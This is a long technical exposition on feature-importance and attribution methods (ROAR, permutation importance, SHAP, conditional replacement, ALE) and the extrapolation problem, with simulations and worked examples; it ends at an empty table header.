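Retraining is one way to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of unfamiliar inputs. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary pictures fell from 76.68% to 0.5% on the altered ones. New networks trained from scratch on altered pictures reached 63.53%, so the remaining tenth of the pixels held enough information for most of the original performance. Lost information therefore explains at most 13 of the 76 points that the first network lost, and the rest came from its unfamiliarity with such pictures.

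Hooker and colleagues turned this into ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a test of attribution methods. They remove the pixels a method ranks most important, retrain the network, and count a larger fall in accuracy as evidence of a better ranking.

Hooker and colleagues first checked the test on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which depended on the quantity to be predicted. They removed inputs in the order given by the worst possible ranking, starting with the 12 useless ones. The original linear model's accuracy fell quickly, but retrained models stayed accurate until the four useful inputs began to be removed. They conclude that testing without retraining makes a bad ranking look good.

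A defender of probing could read the same experiment differently. All 16 inputs share a source of noise, so a linear model can use the 12 supposedly uninformative ones to cancel the noise in the other four. If the original model does this, removing those 12 makes its predictions worse because it relied on them, even though a retrained model can predict well without them. Retraining measures what is still learnable from the data, not what a particular predictor uses. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one whose explanation they are testing.

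A ranking can also score well on the test for reasons unrelated to any model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred attribution maps before using them to remove pixels. Blurring a map can't add information about the network, yet one kind of blur improved the ROAR result in 74 of 81 comparisons and another in 76. The likely reason is the shape of the removed area. On bird photographs, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% when a random rectangle of the same area was removed. Neighbouring pixels resemble one another, so a network can recover far more information when the missing pixels are scattered than when they form one large block.

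For a single trained classifier, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, separate the effects mathematically. They define the predictive power of a set of inputs S as the fall in average loss when the analyst keeps S instead of replacing everything. For the standard loss used to train classifiers, they prove that

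predictive power of S = baseline bias + information − calibration error

The baseline bias is the gap between the true class frequencies and the classifier's output when every input has been replaced. The information is how much its output reveals about the true class when S is kept. The calibration error is the gap between its predicted probabilities and how often the predicted outcomes occur.

For example, suppose half of all patients are ill, and the classifier returns 50% when every input has been replaced, so the baseline bias is 0. When the analyst keeps only a blood test, the classifier always gives one of the two answers a probability of 99%, but that answer is right only 80% of the time. Its output carries about 0.28 bits of information about the illness but loses about 0.62 bits to overconfidence, so the predictive power is −0.34. This negative score makes the blood test look worse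 than useless, although the classifier is extracting information from it.

Decker and colleagues reduce the calibration error by rescaling the classifier's outputs according to how many inputs are missing, which leaves the order of the classes unchanged. Sridhar and colleagues found that a simple linear correction to the outputs reduced the drift towards answers like "healthy", often as well as retraining, which takes more computation. They conclude that the bias is often superficial. But their correction can change which class ranks first, so the analyst is explaining the corrected classifier and has to use it in practice too.

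The effect of deleting text from a language model's input can be a poor guide to how much relevant information the text carried. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) deleted words from yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy over 100 runs from 100% to about 0%. The word was only part of a variable's name and made no difference to the calculation, so lost information can't explain the drop. Yet deleting the background and causal structure that a formal solution needs lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Clarke and colleagues take both results as signs that the models rely on superficial patterns in the questions.

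Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that deletion tests are unreliable for language models in general. A model may still predict a review's sentiment after every word that expresses it has been deleted, because the model relies on what it learned in training. It may also refuse to answer when the text looks unnatural, and a naive score would count the refusal as a large effect of the missing words. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) avoids some of these problems by using a second language model to write more realistic edits.

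### Replies to the objection

Defenders of interventional probing can reply that a predictor's behaviour at odd inputs is still its behaviour. Hase and colleagues state this reply before answering it. For a single trained model, they write, the drop in confidence is unambiguously due to the analyst replacing some features. Asking what the model would have done if such inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model.

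Suppose a developer trains a network to label single words as positive or negative, then explains each label by replacing the word with a placeholder. The training examples never included the placeholder, so the network's output for it depends largely on the network's starting weights and training settings. Each explanation compares the output for a word with the output for the placeholder, so it partly reflects those weights and settings. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned" because people expect them to show what the network learned from the data.

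They recommend training on text with words removed, so that such text is no longer unfamiliar to the model. This raised accuracy on incomplete text by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on complete text by an average of 0.7. A standard score for explanations, the fall in confidence after removing the words an explanation selects, was up to 24 points lower than for ordinary models. Much of a word's apparent importance in an ordinary model may therefore come from the model's reaction to gaps in the text.

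This answer works against explanations that people will misread, but it has less force against an engineer who knows exactly which two outputs the number compares. That engineer has learned something true about the predictor, though Kumar and colleagues would still doubt its relevance. Their example is a product column that doesn't match its factors, and they say only that the output is "not necessarily relevant" to explaining a real case, which allows for cases where it is relevant.

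A second defence is that predictors receive new combinations of feature values once people start using them. If a government gives refrigerators to poor households, its income predictor will soon receive records that were rare in the training survey. An objector can agree and still reject marginal replacement, because shuffling old values predicts new cases poorly. The programme would produce more poor households with refrigerators, but it would not produce newborns with pensions, as shuffling could. An analyst who expects a particular change can instead query the predictor about the cases that change would produce.

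Off-manifold inputs that arise from mistakes are harder for the objector to dismiss, because predictors do receive them. If a nurse enters two blood pressure readings in the wrong order, the record shows a systolic pressure below the diastolic, and the predictor will process it anyway. Users of language models often leave out words. The objector can accept tests of how a predictor handles errors, but should insist on reporting them separately. How a hospital's predictor reacts to swapped readings has no bearing on how much blood pressure matters to its prediction for a patient whose readings are correct.

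Discrimination audits are a harder case for the objection. In Datta and colleagues' example of a moving company, the analyst changes applicants' gender without changing their lifting ability. The objector can reply that this doesn't require impossible applicants, since some women can lift heavy weights and some men can't. The auditor could test only combinations that occur and still vary gender alone.

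That solution fails when another input matches gender exactly. Suppose the company also records a uniform code, one for all men and another for all women. One program reads the gender column, and a second reads the code column. They make the same decision about every applicant, so the objector's principle requires the same explanation for both, but the sensitivity axiom requires different ones. An auditor with black-box access can distinguish the programs only by entering a gender with the wrong code.

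The objector can reply that the difference doesn't matter, because both programs do the same harm to the same people. This is a good answer if the audit is about how the program affects applicants. But refusing impossible queries still has a drawback. Kumar and colleagues show that the result of an audit based on conditional replacement can depend on whether the auditor counts the code, which is a copy of gender, as a separate input. If the decision depends only on gender, counting the code too halves gender's attribution.

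If a rule forbids the program to read the gender column, the reply fails, because the auditor's question is then about the program and can be answered only by testing an impossible input. A reassuring attribution would not settle the question, since people can deliberately make explanations that rely on such inputs misleading. The auditor learns more by changing only the gender entry. If the output changes, the program reads that column, even if no real applicant could have produced the altered record.

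## The extrapolation objection: outputs that the training data do not determine

An auditor can find out whether a program reads gender or uniform code by entering "male" with the women's uniform code. If a programmer wrote the rule, the result reflects the programmer's choice, but if an algorithm learned the rule from data in which the two columns always matched, the result may reflect only how the algorithm breaks ties.

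The extrapolation objection is that importance scores can rely on outputs that the training data do not determine. Far from the training data, a predictor's outputs depend on details of the learning algorithm, such as its tie-breaking rule, its penalty on large weights or its random starting values. A score computed from those outputs partly measures the effects of these details. The objection covers rare combinations of feature values as well as impossible ones, but it would not apply to a predictor whose outputs remained correct far from the data.

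### Equally accurate predictors with different scores

In the earlier data set that records one measurement in two columns, every predictor f_a(x1, x2) = a·x1 + (1 − a)·x2 has zero error on real cases. In a case where both inputs equal t, shuffling the first column replaces its t with another case's value, r. The output changes from t to a·r + (1 − a)·t, so the error is a·(r − t). If the measurement has variance 1, the average of (r − t)² is 2, because r and t are independent draws from the same distribution. Permutation importance, measured as the increase in mean squared error, is therefore 2a² for the first input and 2(1 − a)² for the second.

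| Predictor | Shuffle first column | Shuffle second column | Shuffle both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| a = 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| a = 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| a = −7 | 98 | 128 | 2 |

Shuffling both inputs together keeps them equal, and all these predictors agree when the inputs are equal, so the last column is the same in every row. The other two columns depend entirely on a, which the data do not determine.

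Exact copies are rare, but strongly correlated inputs cause a similar problem. A gradient boosting model fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. When several inputs carry nearly the same signal, tiny numerical differences determine which one a tree splits on. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) calls this choice "effectively arbitrary" and argues that it has lasting effects, because a first tree that uses one input of a correlated pair removes part of that input's signal from the errors that later trees fit. The paper's experiments support the claim that this effect is an important source of unstable SHAP rankings, though not the only one.

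The resulting scores can be too low as well as too high. *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* (2026), which applies permutation importance to a problem in mathematics, warns that shuffling one of two highly correlated inputs may barely affect the performance of a model that can get similar information from the other. This happens with the predictor at a = 1/2, where each input scores 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, half the score from shuffling both columns together, whereas at a = 2 they add up to 10.

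### A simulation with ten inputs

To judge whether a score is wrong, researchers need to know the right answer, so they often generate the data themselves. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, did this in the best-known test of the objection. The published version appeared in 2021 and expands Hooker and Mentch's earlier paper. They used the formula

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise

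where every feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The features are independent of one another, except that in some runs the first two have a correlation parameter of 0.9. (They are transformed versions of two normally distributed variables with that correlation.)

All features have the same spread, so their coefficients give a natural order of importance. The tenth feature comes first, then the ninth, then the first five tied, then the eighth, the seventh and the irrelevant sixth. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou generated 2,000 cases, fitted a random forest, a small neural network and a linear regression, and ranked the inputs by permutation importance. They repeated this 50 times and averaged the ranks.

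When the features were independent, all three kinds of model ranked them correctly, including the tie among the first five. When the first two features were correlated, the linear regressions still ranked all the features correctly, but the forests and networks ranked those two above the third, fourth and fifth, which have the same coefficient as the first two, and often above the ninth, whose coefficient is 20% larger.

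In a second set of runs, the researchers lowered the coefficients of the correlated pair to 0.8, so the pair should have ranked below the third, fourth and fifth inputs. They varied the correlation from 0 to 0.9 and the number of cases from 100 to 5,000. In small data sets, even modest correlations made the pair rank too high. More data removed this error when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong. With strong correlations, the pair's average rank, counting up from the least important input, never fell below 5, when it should have been 4.

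These mistakes would matter to someone who uses the scores to choose features, which is often done by fitting a forest, dropping the lowest-ranked input, and repeating. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou point out that this procedure could keep both members of a correlated pair, even though each adds little once the other is present, and discard features that predict better.

### Why forests misrank correlated inputs

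A decision tree divides the whole input space into regions, called leaves, and averages the training outputs within each one. Some leaves must therefore extend far from the training data.

Suppose the output equals x1 whatever the value of x2, and the training cases lie close to the diagonal where x1 = x2, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forest has two trees with one split each, one at x1 = 0.5 and the other at x2 = 0.5. Both splits divide the training cases in nearly the same way, so both trees return about 0.75 for cases in the upper half and 0.25 for cases in the lower half. For a real case at (0.9, 0.9), the forest returns about 0.75.

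Shuffling the second column could change the case to (0.9, 0.1). The tree that splits on x1 still returns 0.75, but the tree that splits on x2 now returns 0.25, because it puts the case in a leaf whose training cases all have low values of both features. The forest's output drops to 0.5, so the irrelevant input appears to matter.

A tree in a random forest may split on an irrelevant feature because the algorithm considers only a random selection of the inputs at each split. If the selection leaves out x1, the feature correlated with it is the best substitute. On real cases, this substitution reduces accuracy only slightly.

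Hooker, Mentch and Zhou found this pattern in full-sized forests. They generated 200 cases in which the output was x1 plus a little noise, and x1 and x2 had a correlation parameter of 0.9. They repeated this 100 times. Lines of equal output should be vertical on a plot with x1 on the horizontal axis and x2 on the vertical axis. The forests' lines were roughly vertical among the training cases but diagonal outside them. Most of the training data lay near the plot's diagonal, while the shuffled cases filled the whole square, including the two corners without training data, where the forests were wrong.

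When features are independent, shuffling is harmless to forests even though it creates new combinations of feature values. The training cases that share a leaf with a shuffled case tend to be close to it, so the forest's output for that case is a reasonable estimate.

Stretched leaves explain why an irrelevant input gets a positive score, but in the ten-input test both members of the pair were relevant and both ranked too high. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou add that correlation increases the signal available to a split on either input. Splitting the cases at x3 = 0.5 gives two groups whose average outputs differ by 0.5, while splitting at x1 = 0.5 gives a difference of about 0.94, because cases with high x1 also tend to have high x2. Trees therefore split on the pair earlier and more often, and shuffling either input sends more cases into the wrong leaves.

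### Neural networks and linear models far from the data

Neural networks go wrong less predictably. When Hooker, Mentch and Zhou fitted 100 networks to the data in which only x1 mattered, the networks' predictions agreed closely near the training cases but diverged farther away. The researchers compare this to high-degree polynomials, which can swing widely outside the range of the points they fit.

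One might expect such errors to cancel over many networks, but squared error prevents this. If x is a real case and x′ its shuffled version, then averaging over networks gives

average of [f(x′) − f(x)]² = (average of f(x′) − f(x))² + variance of f(x′) − f(x)

The variance can't be negative, so disagreement among the networks raises the average score even if their average output is correct everywhere.

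The same problem appears in the researchers' ICE plots, where individual curves matched the true relationship fairly well within the range of the data but could be far from it elsewhere. The networks' partial dependence plots also varied more between simulations when the features were correlated.

Least-squares linear regression avoids the problem in these simulations for two reasons. One is algebraic. For any predictor, the change in squared error when x becomes x′ is

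[y − f(x′)]² − [y − f(x)]² = [f(x) − f(x′)]² + 2·[y − f(x)]·[f(x) − f(x′)]

In Hooker and Mentch's proof, the second term averages to zero over all shuffles because the least-squares errors y − f(x) sum to zero and are uncorrelated with every input. The first term is the squared weight times the squared change in the shuffled input. Its average is the formula given earlier, which contains no correlation term.

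This shows only that the score reflects the fitted weight. The order is correct because the true relationship is also linear, so a slope estimated from real cases also holds in the corners that contain no data. A correlation of 0.9 makes the two slopes harder to separate, but with 2,000 cases and so little noise, their typical error is still only about 0.02. When the columns are exact copies, the algebra still holds and gives a score of 2a², whatever the value of a.

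Hooker, Mentch and Zhou conclude that large errors require both correlated features and a flexible learning method. A linear regression can be flexible enough. Borgonovo and colleagues predicted Boston home values using a regression that included 13 features and the products of all 78 pairs of them, trained on only about 400 cases. It still predicted held-out cases better than the neural network and random forest they compared it with, explaining about 92% of the variance.

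Shuffling one input, the share of land zoned for large lots, raised this regression's mean squared error by about 220. Always guessing the average home value would have given a much smaller error of about 84, the variance of the home values. When the researchers chose replacement values consistent with the other features, the regression's error rose by 0.72.

SHAP attributions for the same model were just as strange. For one home with a recorded value of $8,800 and a predicted value of $6,000, SHAP attributed $448,000 to the property tax rate. Attributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so those for the other twelve features must have totalled about −$465,000. The software computed the attributions by running the model on altered versions of the home, and at least one of the resulting predictions was around −$1 million. Large attributions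 that nearly cancel would be expected from a predictor like f_a with a = −7, which has weights of −7 and 8 and gives sensible outputs only while the inputs keep their usual relationship.

### Whether the score or the predictor is at fault

In all these simulations, the standard of correctness is the formula that generated the data. A defender of interventional probing can reject that standard. If the predictor in use is f_a with a = 2, shuffling its first input raises its squared error by 8, so a score of 8 is correct. Likewise, the forest's output in the two-tree example does depend on its second input. On this view, either the predictor is wrong or the reader has mistaken a fact about the predictor for a fact about the world.

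Hooker, Mentch and Zhou accept part of this. They distinguish between using a score to summarise a known, fixed function and using it to estimate what the same calculation would give for the true relationship. Their evidence of bias concerns the second use. They say they are not conducting a "model audit", which would describe the fitted predictor itself. For a fixed function, they think the right summary depends on the application.

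Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, also oppose extrapolation, but they state the principle behind the defence. They write that if a bad model produces misleading scores, the problem is with the model, and that the most we can expect from a method is an accurate interpretation of the model being explained.

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-input test, fitting the same three kinds of model with different software, and their results give the defence some support. The linear regression and the network explained about 99% of the variance in new data. The forest explained only 85%, and it was the only model that gave the correlated pair inflated scores. Arguably, this forest had not learned the formula well even for ordinary cases. The network avoided the inflated scores, whereas Hooker, Mentch and Zhou's networks had failed, which also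 suggests that details of training affect the result.

But a predictor can be as accurate as possible on real cases and still give misleading scores. Zhu and Apley generated 10,000 cases with four features. The second and third had a correlation of 0.9, and the fourth was irrelevant. They chose the formula so that the first three features had equally large effects of their own, and the first two also had a joint effect. The first two should therefore tie for most important. A neural network, a boosted tree model and a random forest each explained about 97% of the variance, nearly the most that the noise allowed. The table gives the square roots of their permutation scores, along with the values that follow from applying the same calculation to the true formula:

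| | First input | Second input | Third input | Fourth input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True formula | 2.31 | 2.31 | 1.63 | 0 |
| Neural network | 2.31 | 2.32 | 1.58 | 0.03 |
| Boosted trees | 2.29 | 2.04 | 1.77 | 0.10 |
| Random forest | 2.29 | 1.87 | 2.01 | 0.15 |

The network's scores were almost exactly right, while the forest's scores ranked the third input above the second. Marginal Shapley values were wrong in the same way for both tree models. Zhu and Apley then tested the models on new cases in which all the features were independent. The boosted trees, and especially the forest, were much less accurate on these cases than the network, which probably explains the difference in results.

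In another experiment, Zhu and Apley found that networks with similar accuracy could produce very different marginal Shapley scores. They fitted 100 networks to 100 samples of 200 cases, in which two features were nearly equal and contributed about equally to the output. The scores were close to the truth on average, but in the most extreme case they were 0.689 for the first feature and 0.005 for the second, when both should have been about 0.3.

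These results weaken the reply that the predictor is at fault, because tests on real cases can't detect the fault. Zhu and Apley could find it only because they knew the formula and could compute correct outputs for cases that would almost never occur. An analyst with survey data can't compute these outputs, and has no grounds for preferring the network's ranking to the forest's.

The critics' general answer, given by Kumar and colleagues, is that marginal Shapley values are highly sensitive to properties of a model that have nothing to do with what it learned from its data. They add that a developer can exploit this. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated against a protected group on realistic cases but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations made the models look fair. A developer could do the same in the two-column example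 through the choice of *a*. If one column is gender and the other is a copy of it, setting *a* to 0 gives the gender column a score of zero without changing any decision.

The critics' answer refutes the view that the scores show which features matter in the world. It is also a strong argument against the more modest claim that the scores describe how a model handles real cases, since every f_a handles them identically. But it doesn't apply to an engineer who wants to know how the program would respond to a mismatch between its inputs. Suppose the two columns come from two sensors, and one of them starts sending readings from the wrong machine. The predictor with a = 2 then has a squared error of 8, and the one with a = 1/2 has an error of 0.5. The engineer should prefer a = 1/2, and could learn this from permutation importance but not from accuracy on past data. Likewise, a score of 220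 for zoning is a good reason not to trust the Boston regression on data from another city.

Sarpong and Commey therefore call the marginal value function the natural one for debugging. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) calls extrapolation "a genuine cost" when the question is which features carry information about the prediction, rather than what happens when someone intervenes on them.

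### How large the effect is

Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, try to measure extrapolation directly instead of inferring it from wrong rankings. They compute the average distance between a query to a forest and the training cases in the leaves the query reaches. Before training, they add a column of random numbers that is independent of everything else. Shuffling that column can't break any dependence, so the resulting distances serve as a baseline. If shuffling a real input produces clearly larger distances, the forest is extrapolating.

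Foote and Krizanc tried this on simulated datasets of 500 cases that included two groups of three correlated features. In the group with a correlation of 0.75, the test almost always detected extrapolation, and permutation scores were far above those from conditional replacement, which they treated as correct. In the group with a correlation of 0.25, the test detected little extrapolation and the two kinds of score were close.

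The distances are good evidence that forests extrapolate much more at the higher correlation. The gap between the scores is weaker evidence, because conditional scores fall as correlation rises even for a formula that is known exactly. For a weighted sum of features in groups of three, the conditional score would be about 36% of the marginal score at a correlation of 0.75 and 90% at 0.25. Much of the apparent inflation would therefore remain even if the forests made no errors.

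Foote and Krizanc also analysed 178 wines described by 13 chemical and visual properties. The test indicated more extrapolation for the properties where the two kinds of score differed most, including some of the highest-ranked ones. The test is less useful for data with many features, such as gene measurements, because all distances become similar and it stops detecting extrapolation.

Borgonovo and colleagues' results for their other two Boston models are hard to interpret for the same reason. They describe extrapolation as having a low impact on the network and the forest, and the network's most important inputs stayed the same when they used more realistic replacement values. Yet the network's score for highway access was about 300% higher with ordinary shuffling than with the more realistic values. Both extrapolation and the change in the score's definition contribute to that difference,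 and the comparison doesn't separate them. In their version of the ten-input test, changing the definition alone lowers the correct score of each correlated input from 0.17 to 0.03.

Extrapolation is more of a concern when one input is computed from others. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) concerns telescopes that record flashes of light from particle showers. One input is the logarithm of a flash's brightness divided by the product of its width and length, so shuffling any of these four inputs creates records whose values violate that formula. The study calls the effect on permutation scores "non-negligible".

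On some real data the rankings hardly change. Zhu and Apley fitted a network to 17,333 hours of bicycle rentals in Washington, where month and temperature are highly correlated, as are the day of the week, holidays and working days. They compared permutation scores with their own scores, which use only small changes near real cases. Both methods ranked the hour of the day first by a wide margin and working days second, followed by temperature and the quarter of the year, and they ordered the remaining inputs similarly. Marginal Shapley scores gave the same top four in a different order. Zhu and Apley report this comparison for only one network, so a forest of equal accuracy might have produced a different ranking.

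## Replacing values without breaking dependence

An analyst can avoid impossible records by choosing replacement values that fit the ones kept, changing each input only slightly, discarding implausible records, or training new models without the input in question. Each method requires an extra model or extra assumptions and changes what the score means. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou warn in their subtitle that there is "no free variable importance".

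### Estimating the missing values

Conditional Shapley values require a conditional average for every set S of kept inputs, and the analyst has to estimate these averages from data.

Aas, Jullum and Løland, in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, propose four estimators. The simplest assumes that the features jointly follow a normal distribution. The replaced features then also follow one, with mean

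μ_rest + Σ_rest,S · Σ_S,S⁻¹ · (x_S − μ_S)

where μ stands for the features' averages and each Σ is a block of their covariance matrix. For two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, this is just ρ times the kept value. A Gaussian copula relaxes the assumption. Each feature can have any distribution of its own, and the features need to be jointly normal only after the analyst swaps each value for the normal value of the same rank.

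The empirical estimator assumes no particular shape. It gives each training case the weight

exp(−D² / 2σ²)

where D is a scaled Mahalanobis distance between that case and the explained case, computed on the kept inputs only. It then averages the predictor's outputs with these weights, taking the kept inputs from the explained case and the rest from the training cases. A small σ uses only close matches, which may be few. A very large σ weights all training cases equally, and the result is marginal replacement.

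Close matches become scarce as more inputs are kept, so the fourth estimator uses the empirical method for up to three kept inputs and the normal distribution or the copula for more.

Aas and colleagues tested the estimators on a boosted tree model with ten simulated features whose distributions were skewed and heavy-tailed. The average error, measured as distance from the exact conditional Shapley values, was 1.182 with marginal replacement, 0.377 with the normal distribution, 0.307 with the empirical method and 0.199 with a combination of the last two. Marginal replacement was bound to do badly on this measure, just as conditional replacement was in Janzing and colleagues' experiments, so the comparison among the conditional estimators is more informative. Even the best of these had an error about a sixth as large as the gap between marginal and conditional Shapley values.

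The choice between conditional and marginal replacement can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues also explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 summaries of customers' bank transactions. For one customer, the same group of features raised the predicted risk most under conditional replacement and lowered it most under marginal replacement.

Frye and colleagues use neural networks instead. Their generative estimator is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into a few numbers and reconstructs the record from them. Another network estimates those numbers from the kept inputs alone, so the analyst can sample complete records that fit the kept values.

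Their other estimator, the surrogate, skips the distribution. A network g receives records with random inputs blanked out and learns to reproduce the predictor's output for the full record by minimising the average of

[f(x) − g(x_S)]²

Given only x_S, the best prediction of f's output under squared error is its conditional expectation, the average of f over cases with those values. The surrogate is trained only on the predictor's outputs for real records, so training it doesn't require running the predictor on invented ones.

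On a survey of drug use with ten yes-or-no features, Frye and colleagues could find exact matches in the data and calculate the lowest achievable loss, 0.0436. The surrogate's loss was 0.0441, the generative model's was 0.0536, and marginal replacement's was 0.0634. The excess over the minimum is the mean squared error in v(S), so typical errors in predicted probability were about 0.02, 0.10 and 0.14. The generative model was thus only modestly closer to the conditional values than marginal replacement was. The surrogate also did best on three other data sets, but it must be retrained for every predictor, whereas one generative model works for all predictors that use the same data. With many features or continuous ones, the analyst can't find enough exact matches to calculate the minimum, and so can't tell how far an estimate is from it.

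The case for accepting these difficulties is strongest when the predictor is meant to detect broken dependences. Frye and colleagues simulated 20 features that were all noisy readings of one hidden binary variable. In 1% of records, the first five features were readings of the opposite value from the rest. An outlier detector built from random trees found all of these records, and a correct explanation should give the five features the largest attributions. Marginal Shapley values failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional Shapley values failed much less often. Marginal replacement mixes readings from records with opposite hidden values, so it turns ordinary records into outliers and includes the detector's scores for them in the baseline.

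### Conditional permutation

Permutation importance also has a conditional version, in which the analyst replaces each case's value with one that is plausible given the case's other features, rather than with a random value from the column. Borgonovo and colleagues start from a method by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, which predicts the feature from the others and shuffles only the prediction errors, or residuals.

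Suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and both equal 2 in some case. Predicting the first from the second gives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which leaves a residual of 0.2. If shuffling the residuals replaces this one with −0.5 from another case, the first feature becomes 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3, whereas shuffling the feature's own values could have made it −2 while the second stayed at 2.

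Shuffled residuals can still produce impossible values. If a feature can't exceed 1 and the prediction for a case is 0.95, a residual of 0.1 gives 1.05. Borgonovo and colleagues avoid this by working with ranks:

1. Replace every value in each column with the value that has the same rank in a standard normal distribution.
2. Predict the chosen column's normal scores from those of the other columns, using a flexible regression.
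3. Subtract the predictions from the scores to get the residuals, and shuffle the residuals among the cases.
4. Add each case's new residual to its prediction.
5. Convert the result back to the value of the original feature with the same rank.
6. Run the predictor on the new records and measure the increase in loss.

Step 5 returns only values within the feature's observed range. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new records follow the same distribution as the real ones if a Gaussian copula describes the features' dependence. Under that condition, residuals have the same spread whatever values the other features take, so any case's residual is plausible for any other case.

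The condition can easily fail. For example, households with little schooling might all own one or two appliances, while those with more schooling own anywhere from none to ten. A large residual from a well-schooled household could then give a household with little schooling six appliances. Each value would be in range on its own, but no household with little schooling owns that many appliances.

The ten-input simulation meets the condition by design, because its two correlated features come from a Gaussian copula. With a correlation of 0.9, Borgonovo and colleagues found that their scores for linear regressions and neural networks nearly matched the correct conditional scores, while those for random forests varied more. But the correct scores are themselves different from those for ordinary permutation:

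| Feature | Coefficient | Correct score, features independent | Correct conditional score, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the correlated pair | 1 | 0.167 | 0.033 |
| Third, fourth and fifth | 1 | 0.167 | 0.176 |
| Seventh | 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.044 |

The two correlated features now rank below one whose coefficient is half as large. This is correct for a score that measures what a feature adds when the others are known, since each of the two mostly repeats the other's information. But the ranking still doesn't match the order of the coefficients, which is the standard Hooker, Mentch and Zhou used when they found that forests misranked the pair.

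Borgonovo and colleagues also tried knockoffs, artificial columns that can stand in for the real ones without changing how the features vary together. They generated the knockoffs from the normal scores, as in step 1, and proved a similar guarantee under the same copula condition. Knockoffs and shuffled residuals gave similar results in the ten-input test but not on the Boston homes. For the regression whose error rose by 220 when they shuffled the zoning input, the increase was 54 with knockoffs and 0.72 with shuffled residuals. Both methods estimate the same quantity when their guarantees hold, so at least one of these estimates, which differ by a factor of 75, was badly wrong, and an analyst without a known formula would have trouble telling which.

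### Small steps from real cases

An analyst can avoid most extrapolation without modelling the features' distribution by moving each input only a short way. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced accumulated local effects (ALE) plots for this purpose. For an input x_j, the plot shows

ALE_j(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x_j | X_j = z] dz − constant

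where the integral runs from the lowest value of the feature up to x. The derivative is the predictor's slope in that one input. At each value z, the formula averages the slope over cases that really have that value, and the integral then adds up the averages.

To estimate this, the analyst divides the feature's range into bins. For each case, the analyst runs the predictor with the feature set to the upper edge of the case's bin, then to the lower edge, leaving the other features unchanged. The average difference between the two predictions in a bin is the rise of the curve across that bin.

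Suppose f = 2·x1 + 3·x2, and a household with eight years of schooling (x1) and three appliances (x2) falls in a bin that runs from 6 to 10 years. Setting x1 to 6 and then to 10 gives outputs of 21 and 29, a difference of 8, or 2 per year of schooling. The appliances add 9 to both outputs, so they cancel in the difference, whereas in the conditional averages they raised the slope to 3.5. Apley compares the inflated slope to omitted variable bias in regression, where one variable's coefficient absorbs the effect of another that the analyst left out.

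When features interact, ALE still reflects how they depend on each other. Suppose f = x1·x2, where x1 and x2 are always equal and average 0. The slope of f in x1 is x2, which equals z when x1 = z. Up to a constant, each feature's ALE curve is therefore z²/2, and the two curves add up to the output, z². The partial dependence curve for x1 is x1 times the average of x2, which is 0 everywhere.

Small steps avoid impossible records only if one input can change slightly while the others stay fixed. When two columns are exact copies, even a tiny change to one produces an impossible record. For the predictor a·x1 + (1 − a)·x2, the ALE curve of the first input has slope a, so with a = −7 it falls steeply although the output rises with the measurement that both columns record. Apley's own illustration uses features correlated strongly enough to leave empty regions but weakly enough that their effects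 can still be separated. An input with only two values, such as sex in many data sets, doesn't allow small steps either.

Borgonovo and colleagues built two importance scores from ALE and ran them on the ten-input test. The score that adds up squared differences across bins gave a ranking far from the correct conditional one, and the size of the score depended on the number of bins. The score that averages squared slopes ranked the correlated pair equal to the third, fourth and fifth features. This ranking matches the coefficients, so the score is useful for measuring how strongly the predictor responds to each input, but not what each feature adds to the others.

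### Setting inputs within a plausible region

Taufiq and colleagues keep marginal replacement but discard the records it creates outside a chosen region Z:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z]

When setting some inputs leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, the analyst can estimate the average prediction of the model f over plausible records. They first generate records by marginal replacement, then use a separate classifier g to mark each one as plausible (1) or not (0), and divide the average of f·g by the average of g.

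In Mase and colleagues' example with three yes-or-no features, the marginal average of 1/7 came entirely from one impossible record. If Z excludes that record, the average is 0.

The confined average addresses the objection that marginal replacement uses impossible cases, but not the objection that it gives rare cases too much weight. In the earlier group of 100 households, refrigerators are uncommon but not impossible among those with less schooling. If Z contains all the combinations that occur, the confined average still gives refrigerators a weight of 38% for these households, whereas conditional replacement would use 10%.

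Taufiq and colleagues tested it on two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.85 and a predictor that returned the first input. They chose a region containing 99.9% of cases, then made a second predictor that was identical inside the region but also responded strongly to the second input outside it. The table shows how often each method ranked the second input first among 500 cases:

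| Value function | Original predictor | Predictor altered outside the region |
|---|---|---|
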